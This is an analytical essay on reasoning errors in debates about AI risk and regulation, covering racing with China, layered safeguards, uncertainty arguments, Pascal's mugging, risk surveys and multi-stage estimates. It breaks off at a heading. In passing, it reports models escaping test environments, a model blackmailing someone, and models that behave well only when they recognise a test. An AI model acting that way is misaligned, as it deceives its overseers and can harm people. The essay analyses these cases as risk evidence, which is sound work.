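When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in September 2026, President Trump said such efforts were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The concern about China is a reasonable objection to the United States slowing down on its own. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The objection is much weaker against a treaty that binds both countries, because it then depends on what China would do if the United States also stopped.

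That depends on what the Chinese government wants. If it would rather race than have both countries stop, it will not sign, or will sign and cheat. If it would rather both stop but fears that the Americans will cheat, good inspections could solve the problem. The evidence is mixed. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that all parties should work together on AI, but condemned Amodei's essay for "fearmongering". The essay had also called for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so the spokesperson was not rejecting an equal bargain. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like while those restrictions continued. In December, however, Chinese AI experts rejected calls to slow down while supporting safety measures and global cooperation (Kanchwala 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). This is more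 direct evidence against China agreeing to a long halt, though experts do not decide what their government signs.

Trump has also said that "whoever wins AI wins", a remark that Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On this view a country must race or lose. Presenting two options as the only ones is a false dilemma, and this one leaves out several:

- Slow down without stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the plan: independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on common standards, and their governments would then try to coordinate with others, including China.
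- Use part of a lead. A country that is six months ahead could spend three of them on safety and still be ahead.
- Prepare to slow down later. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest developing ways to verify an agreement now, before anyone knows whether countries will need one.
- Agree on something narrower. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) treats this as a precedent for talks about losing control of AI. It is a modest one, because neither country had to give up much.

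The slogan also assumes that the country that builds superintelligence first wins. If the system is misaligned, that country loses along with everyone else. Someone who favours racing could reply that a careful American company is more likely to avoid this than a Chinese one. That may be true, but it's an argument for staying ahead, not for racing as fast as possible, which would leave the company less time to be careful.

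### Safety tests that miss some dangers

Scher and Thiergart warn that "the science of evaluations is still in its early stages" and that people may be unable to verify many important properties of AI systems. They are right to doubt how much the tests can establish, but it doesn't follow that the tests are useless.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test catches six of those 10 and never fails a safe model. The test would reduce the number of dangerous models companies release from 10 to four. It is worth having unless it is very expensive or makes companies more reckless.

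The same numbers show why "It passed, so it is safe" is wrong. Of the 94 models that pass, four are dangerous, so passing lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent. The four may also be the worst of the 10, if they passed because they were clever enough to recognise the test and behave well during it. In that case the test has prevented more than half of the dangerous releases but perhaps much less than half of the harm.

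Safety tests can also do harm themselves. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models in the summer of 2026, all of which happened during testing. In Meta's case, a mistake in the test setup gave the model access to the internet. These incidents are a sound objection to testing dangerous abilities in a badly isolated environment, but they don't justify releasing the models untested, since a model that can get out of a test environment can do at least as much damage when customers connect it to the internet on purpose.

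Because every test misses something, developers combine tests with other safeguards, such as monitoring a model while it works and restricting what it can reach. Suppose there are three safeguards and each stops 80 per cent of failures. If they are independent, a failure gets past all three with probability

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8 per cent. Of every 1,000 failures, eight get through. But if all three safeguards miss exactly the same failures, the second and third add nothing, and 200 get through, or 20 per cent.

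The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 failures have a common cause that defeats every safeguard, such as a model that knows how all three work. Each safeguard still misses 200 failures in total, so it misses 100 of the other 900. If those misses are independent, only about one of the 900 gets past all three. In total, about 101 failures, or 10 per cent, get through, and nearly all of them come from the common cause. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, so it would be better to find one that works differently. Amodei's embedded evaluators might be an example, because they would examine how a company trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test might not fool someone who can see what its training rewarded.

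Critics who multiply the failure rates of safeguards should explain why they think the safeguards are independent, and so should companies that advertise several layers of protection. But even in the worst case here, the safeguards stop 80 per cent of failures. The possibility that they could all fail together is therefore a reason to expect less of them, but it doesn't justify removing them.

### Real companies and ideal regulators

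People who favour regulation can also commit the nirvana fallacy by comparing real companies with an ideal regulator, an error Demsetz called thinking the grass is always greener. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that AI developers do not know how to control systems smarter than themselves. It proposes outlawing the pursuit of superintelligence in Britain and suggests the existing AI Security Institute as the regulator "to monitor development and enforce this prohibition".

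The criticism of the companies may be entirely right, but it does not show that the institute could do what the article asks. The institute has technical expertise, but New Humanist points out that the British and American institutes only make recommendations, which companies can ignore. Enforcing a ban would require different powers and probably different staff. The American institute also receives only about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Americans who want a federal agency to supervise AI should therefore consider what an agency could do with the funding Congress might actually give it.

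Rejecting a weak regulator without considering the alternative would be just as unfair. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the main AI companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The writer Robert Wright, in a conversation with Shapira, described it as the companies "saying they'll police themselves and coordinate". An underfunded agency could well be better than such a commitment.

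Fist and colleagues avoid both errors. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the downsides, partly because governments might regulate badly. They therefore look for measures that would have few downsides even if the danger turned out to be small, and that would not create a regulator somebody could easily misuse.

Some objections to a law concern what its text would do. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also outlaw systems with any "precursor" trait, meaning one that could lead to superintelligence, such as the ability to automate AI research. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), notes that the sponsors say today's models can do this, so by their own account the bill would ban systems that already exist. Schlangen is comparing the bill with current law, so this is not the nirvana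 fallacy. The objection is strong because people would lose tools they use now. Supporters could accept that loss or narrow the definition.

New Humanist raises a more general worry, that fear of superintelligence could "harden law into tyranny" if democracies adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms. The worry is reasonable, because governments have done this in response to other fears. But as an argument against regulation, it would compare the worst kind of law with a world in which AI turns out to be harmless. New Humanist makes the warning conditional by introducing it with the words "If they're wrong", referring to the people who predict a catastrophe. Anyone who uses the warning against a particular law has to estimate how likely that law is to be abused and weigh this against the danger the law would reduce.

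Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their treaty, such as the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they say, between one and ten people might end up with unrivalled power. This argument also assumes something close to a worst case, in which nobody restrains those people. A fair comparison would either take the worst case for both options or estimate how likely each is to go badly.

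The comparison also depends on how the law is written. New Humanist argues that AI laws should be limited in scope, open to challenge and reversible, and criticises the European Union's AI Act for having no sunset clause, a date on which a law expires unless lawmakers renew it. A sunset clause in an emergency law would make lasting abuse less likely while letting lawmakers keep the law in force for as long as they thought the danger continued.

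### Safety methods without a guarantee

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) bases its case for building advanced AI on the claim that developers and governments can change the size of the risk. Amodei concedes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", but thinks that the right choices can make them very small. Replying that a safety method is unacceptable if it leaves any risk would be the nirvana fallacy, since nobody has a method that leaves none.

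Zvi Mowshowitz gives a better answer in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He calls the standard of safety Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate" and concludes that setting a good example does not justify racing to superintelligence. He is judging how much risk would remain, and comparing Anthropic's strategy with not racing. Britain's AI Security Institute gives some support to his claim about the risk. It wrote in a letter to Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The techniques might still prove adequate, but a company that intends to rely on them needs evidence that they will.

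People usually defend a very high standard by arguing that some problems allow no second attempt. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest safety problems to appear only when AI systems are so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They apply this argument to the plan of having AI systems do the safety research, which they accept might work but call "an irresponsible gamble" because nobody can be confident that it will.

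A skydiver also gets only one attempt. An unreliable parachute is far better than none for a skydiver who has already jumped, but it is a good reason for someone still on the plane to stay there. Similarly, having only one attempt at superintelligence is a reason to delay it until the methods are better, not to abandon the methods.

Scher and colleagues also say that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is "unacceptable". Most people would agree, but this settles the choice only if some other option is safer, and a halt has risks too. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that ten more years of research would cut this to 2 per cent. During those years, however, there is a 5 per cent chance that a secret project builds it first, with so little care that the risk is 50 per cent. The total risk with the halt is then

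0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.4%

which is less than half the risk of going ahead. The halt stops being safer once the chance of a secret project rises above one in six. These figures are only an illustration, and they leave out the diseases that AI might have cured in those ten years. But someone who agrees with Scher and colleagues about every danger of superintelligence could still reject their treaty if they thought the chance of successful cheating was, say, one in four.

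## Arguments from uncertainty and missing evidence

Nobody knows how likely a superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe, or how often a secret project would succeed under a ban. Some people infer from this ignorance that AI will probably turn out fine, and others that it will probably turn out badly. Neither conclusion follows, because not knowing what will happen isn't evidence for either outcome.

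### The safe-uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, points out that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI for the same reason. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can predict the longer-term effects of a radically new technology such as AI.
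2. When nobody can predict the effects, every specific scenario is unlikely.
3. Human extinction is one of these specific scenarios.

Cowen concludes that existential risk from AI is only "a distant possibility", like any other future people might imagine, and that we should "take the plunge".

Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, describes the fallacy of inferring that things will be fine because the outcome is very uncertain. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody could say what would happen next, but few people would find that reassuring. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want to do, such as buy uranium or convert us to their religion, and conclude that the chance of their killing everyone is only 1 per cent. A longer list would make the estimate even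 smaller, although nothing about the ship would have changed.

The weakest step in Cowen's argument is premise 3. Many different scenarios could end in extinction. Suppose there are 1,000 scenarios, each with a probability of 0.1 per cent. If 200 of them end in extinction, the risk is 20 per cent, even though each one is very unlikely. Mowshowitz's *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* similarly argues that most futures go badly once people no longer supply the intelligence that shapes events, whatever the details. This strong claim needs its own defence, but the unlikelihood of each scenario does not count against it.

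Cowen could instead rely on the historical record. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none has killed everyone. Alexander answers that a more intelligent species has also emerged about a dozen times in the human line, and that each time it wiped out its predecessor. The first comparison suggests a risk near zero and the second a risk near 100 per cent. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but could not easily wipe them out. Any of these comparisons might be informative, but people who rely on one have to explain why AI resembles that case more than the others.

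Cowen also suspects that pessimism comes too easily, because destroying is easier than creating, and so it is easier to describe how the world might end than how it might hold together. This is a good reason to discount a vivid story about doom, but a discount has to start from some estimate, and Cowen does not give one. Alexander complains that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 1 per cent or 33 per cent, which would justify very different policies.

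Cowen's best defence is that people face radical uncertainty with or without AI, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. With AI, they at least get its benefits, which may include help with other existential risks. He imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land safely, and answers that staying on the ground is not an option. Cowen also supports alignment work and has funded some of it.

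This avoids the fallacy because it compares real options, and it is a good answer to anyone who hopes the world can stay as it is. But people could also develop AI more slowly, and uncertainty about every option gives no reason to prefer the fastest. Cowen argues against waiting by predicting that international cooperation will fail and that delay could bring a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He may be right, but these are forecasts about world politics, and someone who is radically agnostic about the future should not be very confident in them.

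Insurers, who have money at stake, do not treat uncertainty about a danger as a sign of safety. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that an American standards-provider for the insurance industry has released a template excluding damage by generative AI from many kinds of claim, and that several large firms want to exclude such threats too. Insurers cannot price these threats because the evidence is thin, but they would cover them cheaply if they thought thin evidence meant low risk.

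The opposite mistake is to argue that AI will probably cause a catastrophe because nobody can rule one out. Nobody can rule out that a particular lottery ticket will win, but it probably won't. Alexander comes close to this mistake when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. That rule can't work for every statement because, as with the principle of indifference, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. His further claim that anyone with a different estimate needs a specific case for it is more defensible. That requirement applies to high estimates as well as low ones.

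Real uncertainty should usually make people less confident in either extreme. A commenter on Mowshowitz's reply observed that if nobody can tell how safe AI is, optimists should become more pessimistic and committed pessimists like Eliezer Yudkowsky should become more optimistic.

### "There is no evidence"

"There is no evidence" may mean that researchers looked carefully and found nothing, or that nobody has looked. Alexander recalls that when people first worried that the new coronavirus might spread between humans, doctors searched the literature, found no study of the question and announced that there was no evidence it could, although there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

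Finding no evidence of a danger counts against it only to the extent that the search would have found the danger if it were there. This is why passing a weak safety test proves little. Suppose that 20 of every 100 AI models would secretly sabotage safety research if they had the chance, and that no search ever wrongly flags an innocent model. If a thorough search exposes 16 of the 20, a model with a clean result has only about a 5 per cent chance of being a saboteur. If a poor search exposes just one, the chance is still about 19 per cent, barely lower than the 20 per cent chance with no search at all. Someone could say in all three cases that there is no evidence against the model.

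According to Hindustan Times, Cowen wants people who forecast doom to bet on it in financial markets, since signs of a coming disaster should affect prices before the disaster happens. If they refuse to bet, or bet and lose, that might suggest their fears are groundless.

The lack of market bets on human extinction from AI is weak evidence against it. Markets respond to some of AI's dangers. Shares of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, more than doubled in six months, partly because of concern about AI-enabled hacking. But nobody can collect winnings after extinction, so investors have little reason to bet on it unless they expect prices to fall well beforehand. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, notes that the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety is mostly optimistic, such as buying Nvidia shares. That makes sense if they expect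 AI to become extremely valuable before it becomes deadly, so a booming market fits their view about as well as it fits an optimist's.

In 2023 Cowen also asked well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how the world is supposed to end, as *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* records. In a post on Marginal Revolution (2023), he asked GPT-4 to find a refereed paper with a model showing that the risk is fairly high. The request is reasonable, because anyone who builds a model has to state every assumption, and critics can then change them one at a time. But a model of AI takeover would need figures for things nobody has measured, such as how often training produces dangerous goals, so the results of one built today would mostly reflect its builder's assumptions. The lack of a model is therefore better evidence about the state of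 the research than about the size of the risk.

### Who has to prove what

The technology investor Marc Andreessen argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and that people who predict an AI catastrophe have not provided any. The first point is a sound rule about what to believe. Raising a claim's probability from one in 1,000 to one in two requires evidence that is about 1,000 times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.

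It is less obvious which claim is extraordinary. "A machine will kill everyone" sounds extraordinary, but so does "People will build something far more capable than themselves and always remain in charge of it." A commenter on Astral Codex Ten calls this dispute "null hypothesis football". One side assumes the risk is zero until somebody proves otherwise, the other assumes AI is dangerous until somebody proves it safe, and each claims victory when the other fails to provide proof.

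The rule also concerns belief, and people often act on dangers they think unlikely. Courts and regulators assign the burden of proof based on which mistake would be worse. A criminal court acquits a defendant who is probably guilty if there is reasonable doubt, because most people think it worse to punish an innocent person than to free a guilty one. A drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it, because a harmful drug could injure thousands of people before anyone noticed.

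The same comparative test applies to AI. If a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as a year's delay, the test favours the delay whenever it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point, and nobody has to prove that a catastrophe is likely. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases will think delay more harmful and require a larger reduction in risk. That argument supports Andreessen's position better than the slogan about extraordinary proof does, because opponents can debate how many people a delay would harm.

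Governments and AI companies can't suspend judgement until better evidence arrives in the way scientists can. If they don't restrict development in the meantime, companies will go on training more powerful models, and if they stop it, people lose whatever benefits those models would have brought. Neither side can therefore claim that its policy should win by default. The time needed to get better evidence also matters. A three-month pause to finish an experiment that could reveal dangerous goals is much easier to justify than an indefinite pause with no plan for learning anything.

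### Theories that no observation could count against

Andreessen also objects that theories of AI doom are untestable, and asks what would falsify them. The claim that a superintelligence built by current methods will kill everyone could be tested by building one, but if the claim were true, nobody would survive to record the result. Testing the claim that such a system would be safe requires the same experiment, so this kind of untestability cannot favour either side. It is fairer to ask that a theory of superintelligence make predictions about weaker systems, which people can test safely.

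Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this demand of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. The book predicts that current training methods will give AI systems preferences very unlike ours, and that sufficiently powerful systems will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

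Barnett and colleagues object that the book supports this with parables instead of experiments. Its main chapter on misalignment includes an 800-word conversation between two aliens and a series of stories about an invented AI company. An online appendix lists real incidents, such as a Claude model blackmailing someone, a Grok model calling itself "MechaHitler" and a version of ChatGPT flattering its users. But Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, antisemitism and flattery are familiar human behaviour, so these incidents fit a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. They add that the incidents are rare.

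Barnett and colleagues also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it to sound friendly and systems with many different goals could do so. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office of plotting to poison everyone. Many motives could explain the biscuits, they argue, but the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict how easy it would be to make language models friendly, then declared their theory compatible with the result.

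One commenter on the essay's Effective Altruism Forum repost argues that some dangerous behaviour should appear only in very capable systems. If deception is beyond today's models, its absence in them is weak evidence about later ones. Another commenter argues that preferences need not be alien to be dangerous, since one person with ordinary selfish preferences and superhuman abilities could also cause a disaster. This considerably weakens the point about human drives, because a superintelligence that blackmails people is just as dangerous if humans do it too.

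The first reply is reasonable but incomplete. Engineers can predict that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried, but they trust the prediction because they have tested the theory behind it on other bridges and on samples of steel. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory with some evidence behind it, not for evidence from an existing superintelligence. A theory that applies only to future systems can't meet that request.

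### Good behaviour and bad behaviour

Probability theory gives a more exact way to tell whether someone is protecting a theory from evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a new system has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned, and that in any one test a misaligned system behaves well 90 per cent of the time and an aligned one 99 per cent.

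If the system behaves well, the probability that it is misaligned becomes

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.99) = 0.180 / 0.972 ≈ 18.5%

If it behaves badly, the probability becomes

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.020 / 0.028 ≈ 71%

Good behaviour lowers the estimate slightly, and bad behaviour raises it a great deal. Before the test, the chance of good behaviour is 97.2 per cent and the chance of bad behaviour is 2.8 per cent. Weighted by these chances, the two new estimates average exactly the original 20 per cent.

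Whatever the probabilities are, the two possible results of a test cannot both raise the estimate of how dangerous a model is. Some people say that a misbehaving model is showing its real goals and that a well-behaved one must be hiding them. If both results were reasons to think the model more dangerous, these people should have raised their estimate before running the test.

Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid this mistake by accepting that good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment, while still treating bad behaviour as strong evidence of misalignment, as in the example. But weak evidence accumulates, and if the system behaves well in ten independent tests, the probability that it is misaligned falls to about 9 per cent. People now use AI systems millions of times a day, so friendly behaviour should be at least some evidence of alignment.

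The best answer from people who dismiss good behaviour as evidence of alignment is that the tests aren't independent. A system that behaves well because it knows what its trainers want will do so in the tenth test for the same reason as in the first. In the extreme case, misaligned and aligned systems both behave well 99 per cent of the time, so good behaviour leaves the estimated probability of misalignment at 20 per cent however often people see it. But bad behaviour leaves it there too, because both kinds of system misbehave equally often. Anyone who dismisses good behaviour completely must therefore stop citing misbehaviour in general as evidence of misalignment, though they could still cite a particular kind that aligned systems never show.

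The rule also applies to the critics. If they count years of friendly chatbots as evidence that AI systems share our aims, they must also count blackmail and cheating by AI systems as evidence against that claim, even if this evidence is weaker because such behaviour is rare.

How much an incident should change the estimate depends on how likely it was under each hypothesis. In an interview with Mounk, Jerry Kaplan compares OpenAI's decision to disable its model's safety controls before the July break-in to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens. If he is right, something like the break-in was likely whether or not the model was misaligned, so it should barely change the estimate. Someone who thinks an aligned model would have stayed within its limits even without the controls should raise their estimate a lot. It would be more useful for both to say before the next test how they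 expect an aligned model to behave than to argue about the break-in.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Even people who think an AI catastrophe very unlikely might worry about it because the loss would be so great. Critics often compare this reasoning to an argument for religious belief by the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal:

1. There is some chance, however small, that God exists and rewards believers with infinite happiness.
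2. Believing costs only something finite.
3. People should choose whatever has the greatest expected value, which is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability.

Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite reward is infinite, so Pascal concluded that people should try to believe in God. The usual objection is that the same reasoning would also recommend disbelief, since there is some chance that a god rewards only people who don't believe.

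Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment due to Yudkowsky and later developed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, shows that the problem can arise without infinite payoffs. A stranger asks you for £10 and promises to use magic to bring back £1,000 trillion tomorrow. You think the chance that this is true is only one in a trillion. But a trillionth of £1,000 trillion is £1,000, so the offer looks like a bargain. If you lower the probability, the stranger can promise more. Anyone who always follows expected value will therefore do what the stranger asks if the promised reward is large enough.

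Some arguments about AI can produce an enormous estimate of risk without explaining how the harm would happen, because they count so much as exposed to it. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. For AI, he observes, the exposure could include every human life until the sun burns out, while the hazard is just "AI", a term without a precise meaning.

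A commenter on Astral Codex Ten parodied the argument by supposing that alien warships might be on their way to demolish the Earth and that only rapid progress in AI could save us. The commenter wrote that there is no evidence against this either, and asked, "Are you willing to take that chance?" Someone can always invent an opposing danger, just as critics of Pascal's wager can invent a rival god.

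In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives a more ordinary example of expected value. If mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 per cent, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This counts only people alive now, and one in 1,000 is not a tiny probability by the standards of everyday safety. If 1,000 mathematicians did the work, each would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million on average. Asking them to do it is still not a Pascal's mugging, just as asking a million people to vote is not, because the group's effect is not tiny even though each person's is.

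The argument becomes more Pascalian if the reduction shrinks and the stakes grow to compensate. In expectation, a one in a trillion reduction would save less than a hundredth of a life among people alive today, but 10,000 lives if one counts 10,000 trillion possible future people. Gowers does not need to count those future people, but he does need some reason to think that mathematicians could make a difference as large as 0.1 per cent.

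### Are the probabilities tiny?

The usual reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging is that people who study AI do not think the probability of catastrophe is tiny. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Of these, 1,321 answered a general question about the probability of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was about 16 per cent.

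More recent estimates are also far higher than the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The experts estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The table gives the median estimates for two scenarios, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best people.

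| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Individual estimates differ far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 99.9 per cent from Roman Yampolskiy, 20 per cent from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and less than 0.01 per cent from Yann LeCun, though people define "doom" differently. Forecasters with good records are usually among the less worried. One group of them, together with other experts, put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 0.38 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). That is about one in 260, which is low but far higher than one in a trillion.

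Critics answer that these numbers have little basis. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by our wishes. She thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but says forecasts are "all over the place because we are clueless". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects that nobody has a framework for assigning such probabilities, and that most AI insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields where they expect the disaster to begin.

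The surveys give these critics plenty of support. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median estimate of between 40 and 60 per cent on a question similar to one on which researchers' median was 5 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so the result is better evidence of who attended than of the risk from AI. Selection could also affect surveys of researchers. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions in the researchers' survey are written from a doomer's point of view, which might discourage some sceptics from answering. Katja Grace, who leads that survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings of its methods have made it seem less robust than it is.

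Disagreements about AI risk may persist even when people learn more about the subject or discuss it at length. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Learning more might make them more concerned, or people who are already worried might be more likely to study safety. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Koçak and colleagues note that months of structured discussion did little to bring the two groups closer.

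Language models agree with one another much more closely than the researchers do, but their agreement is not independent confirmation. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the same question the researchers had answered. The models' median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the researchers. But 18 per cent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written.

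These are good reasons not to take any single figure seriously, but they do not show that the probability is tiny. Someone who cannot decide between the concerned experts and the sceptics might give each group's estimate equal weight and arrive at about 10 per cent. Critics could fairly object that this gives far too much weight to a poorly grounded number. But if they gave the concerned experts only 1 per cent of the weight, the result would still be about 0.3 per cent. To get down to one in a trillion, they would have to be almost certain that both groups' estimates are far too high, which is hard to defend if everyone is as clueless as Véliz says.

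The critics' objection is stronger against policies with large downsides. If AI had a 0.12 per cent chance of killing everyone alive today, the expected loss would be nearly ten million lives. A measure that removed a tenth of that risk would save about a million lives in expectation, enough to justify a good deal of safety research even on the sceptics' own figure. A worldwide halt lasting decades could do far more harm than the loss of a million lives, through lost medicines and slower growth, so its supporters need to show that the probability is higher, using better evidence than a survey.

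## Multiplying the probabilities of many steps

A survey answer such as "5 per cent" doesn't show how the respondent arrived at it. Some writers therefore break a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the estimates. This makes disagreements easier to locate, but modest errors in the estimates can combine into a very large error in the result.

### "All of these" and "any one of these"

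Suppose a catastrophe happens only if A, B and C all happen. Its probability is then

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If each of these figures is 50 per cent, the answer is 12.5 per cent. If any one of the three would be enough, the sum is different. One multiplies the chances that each fails to happen and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − P(not A) × P(not B given not A) × P(not C given neither A nor B)

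With 50 per cent throughout, this gives 87.5 per cent.

The word "given" matters because earlier outcomes can change the probability of later ones. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails, then tosses it ten times. Each toss has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but the chance of ten heads is also 50 per cent, because if the first toss lands heads, the other nine are certain to as well. Multiplying the ten separate probabilities would wrongly give one in 1,024.

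### Trump's six stages

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an event look improbable by splitting it into many steps and underestimating the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes the original example. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at most a 50 per cent chance of passing each. Since 0.5⁶ is about 1.6 per cent, he put Trump's overall chance at 2 per cent.

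Trump's nomination alone doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because events with a 2 per cent chance happen one time in 50. The better evidence is from late March 2016, when Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75 per cent chance of the nomination.

A simple model shows what may have gone wrong. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, who would pass each stage 80 per cent of the time, or a weak one, who would pass each 20 per cent of the time. Before the race, every stage looks like a 50 per cent chance. But the chance of passing all six is

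0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 13%

and a candidate who has passed four has about a 64 per cent chance of passing the other two, because by then he is almost certainly a strong one. Silver had compared Trump with candidates who faded, such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, as Morris (2016) recalls. He may have kept picturing a candidate like them even when estimating the final stages.

Silver diagnosed the error differently, saying that his early forecasts "weren't based on a statistical model" (Business Insider, *NATE SILVER*). *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) reports that he also suggested he should have started at 10 to 12 per cent. Raising the probability at each stage from 50 to only about 69 per cent would have produced 11 per cent.

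Yudkowsky adds that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes almost anything look unlikely. He says they also treat optional stages as necessary. For example, Trump collected so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place.

Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason this way. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the odds that cryonics will work Yudkowsky had also criticised, disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Businesses routinely multiply the rates for each step to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the total. But a business can measure what share of the people who reach one step go on to the next. Nobody has such measurements for an AI takeover, so people have to estimate each step by imagining that the earlier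 ones have happened, which Kaufman admits is hard.

### Carlsmith's six premises

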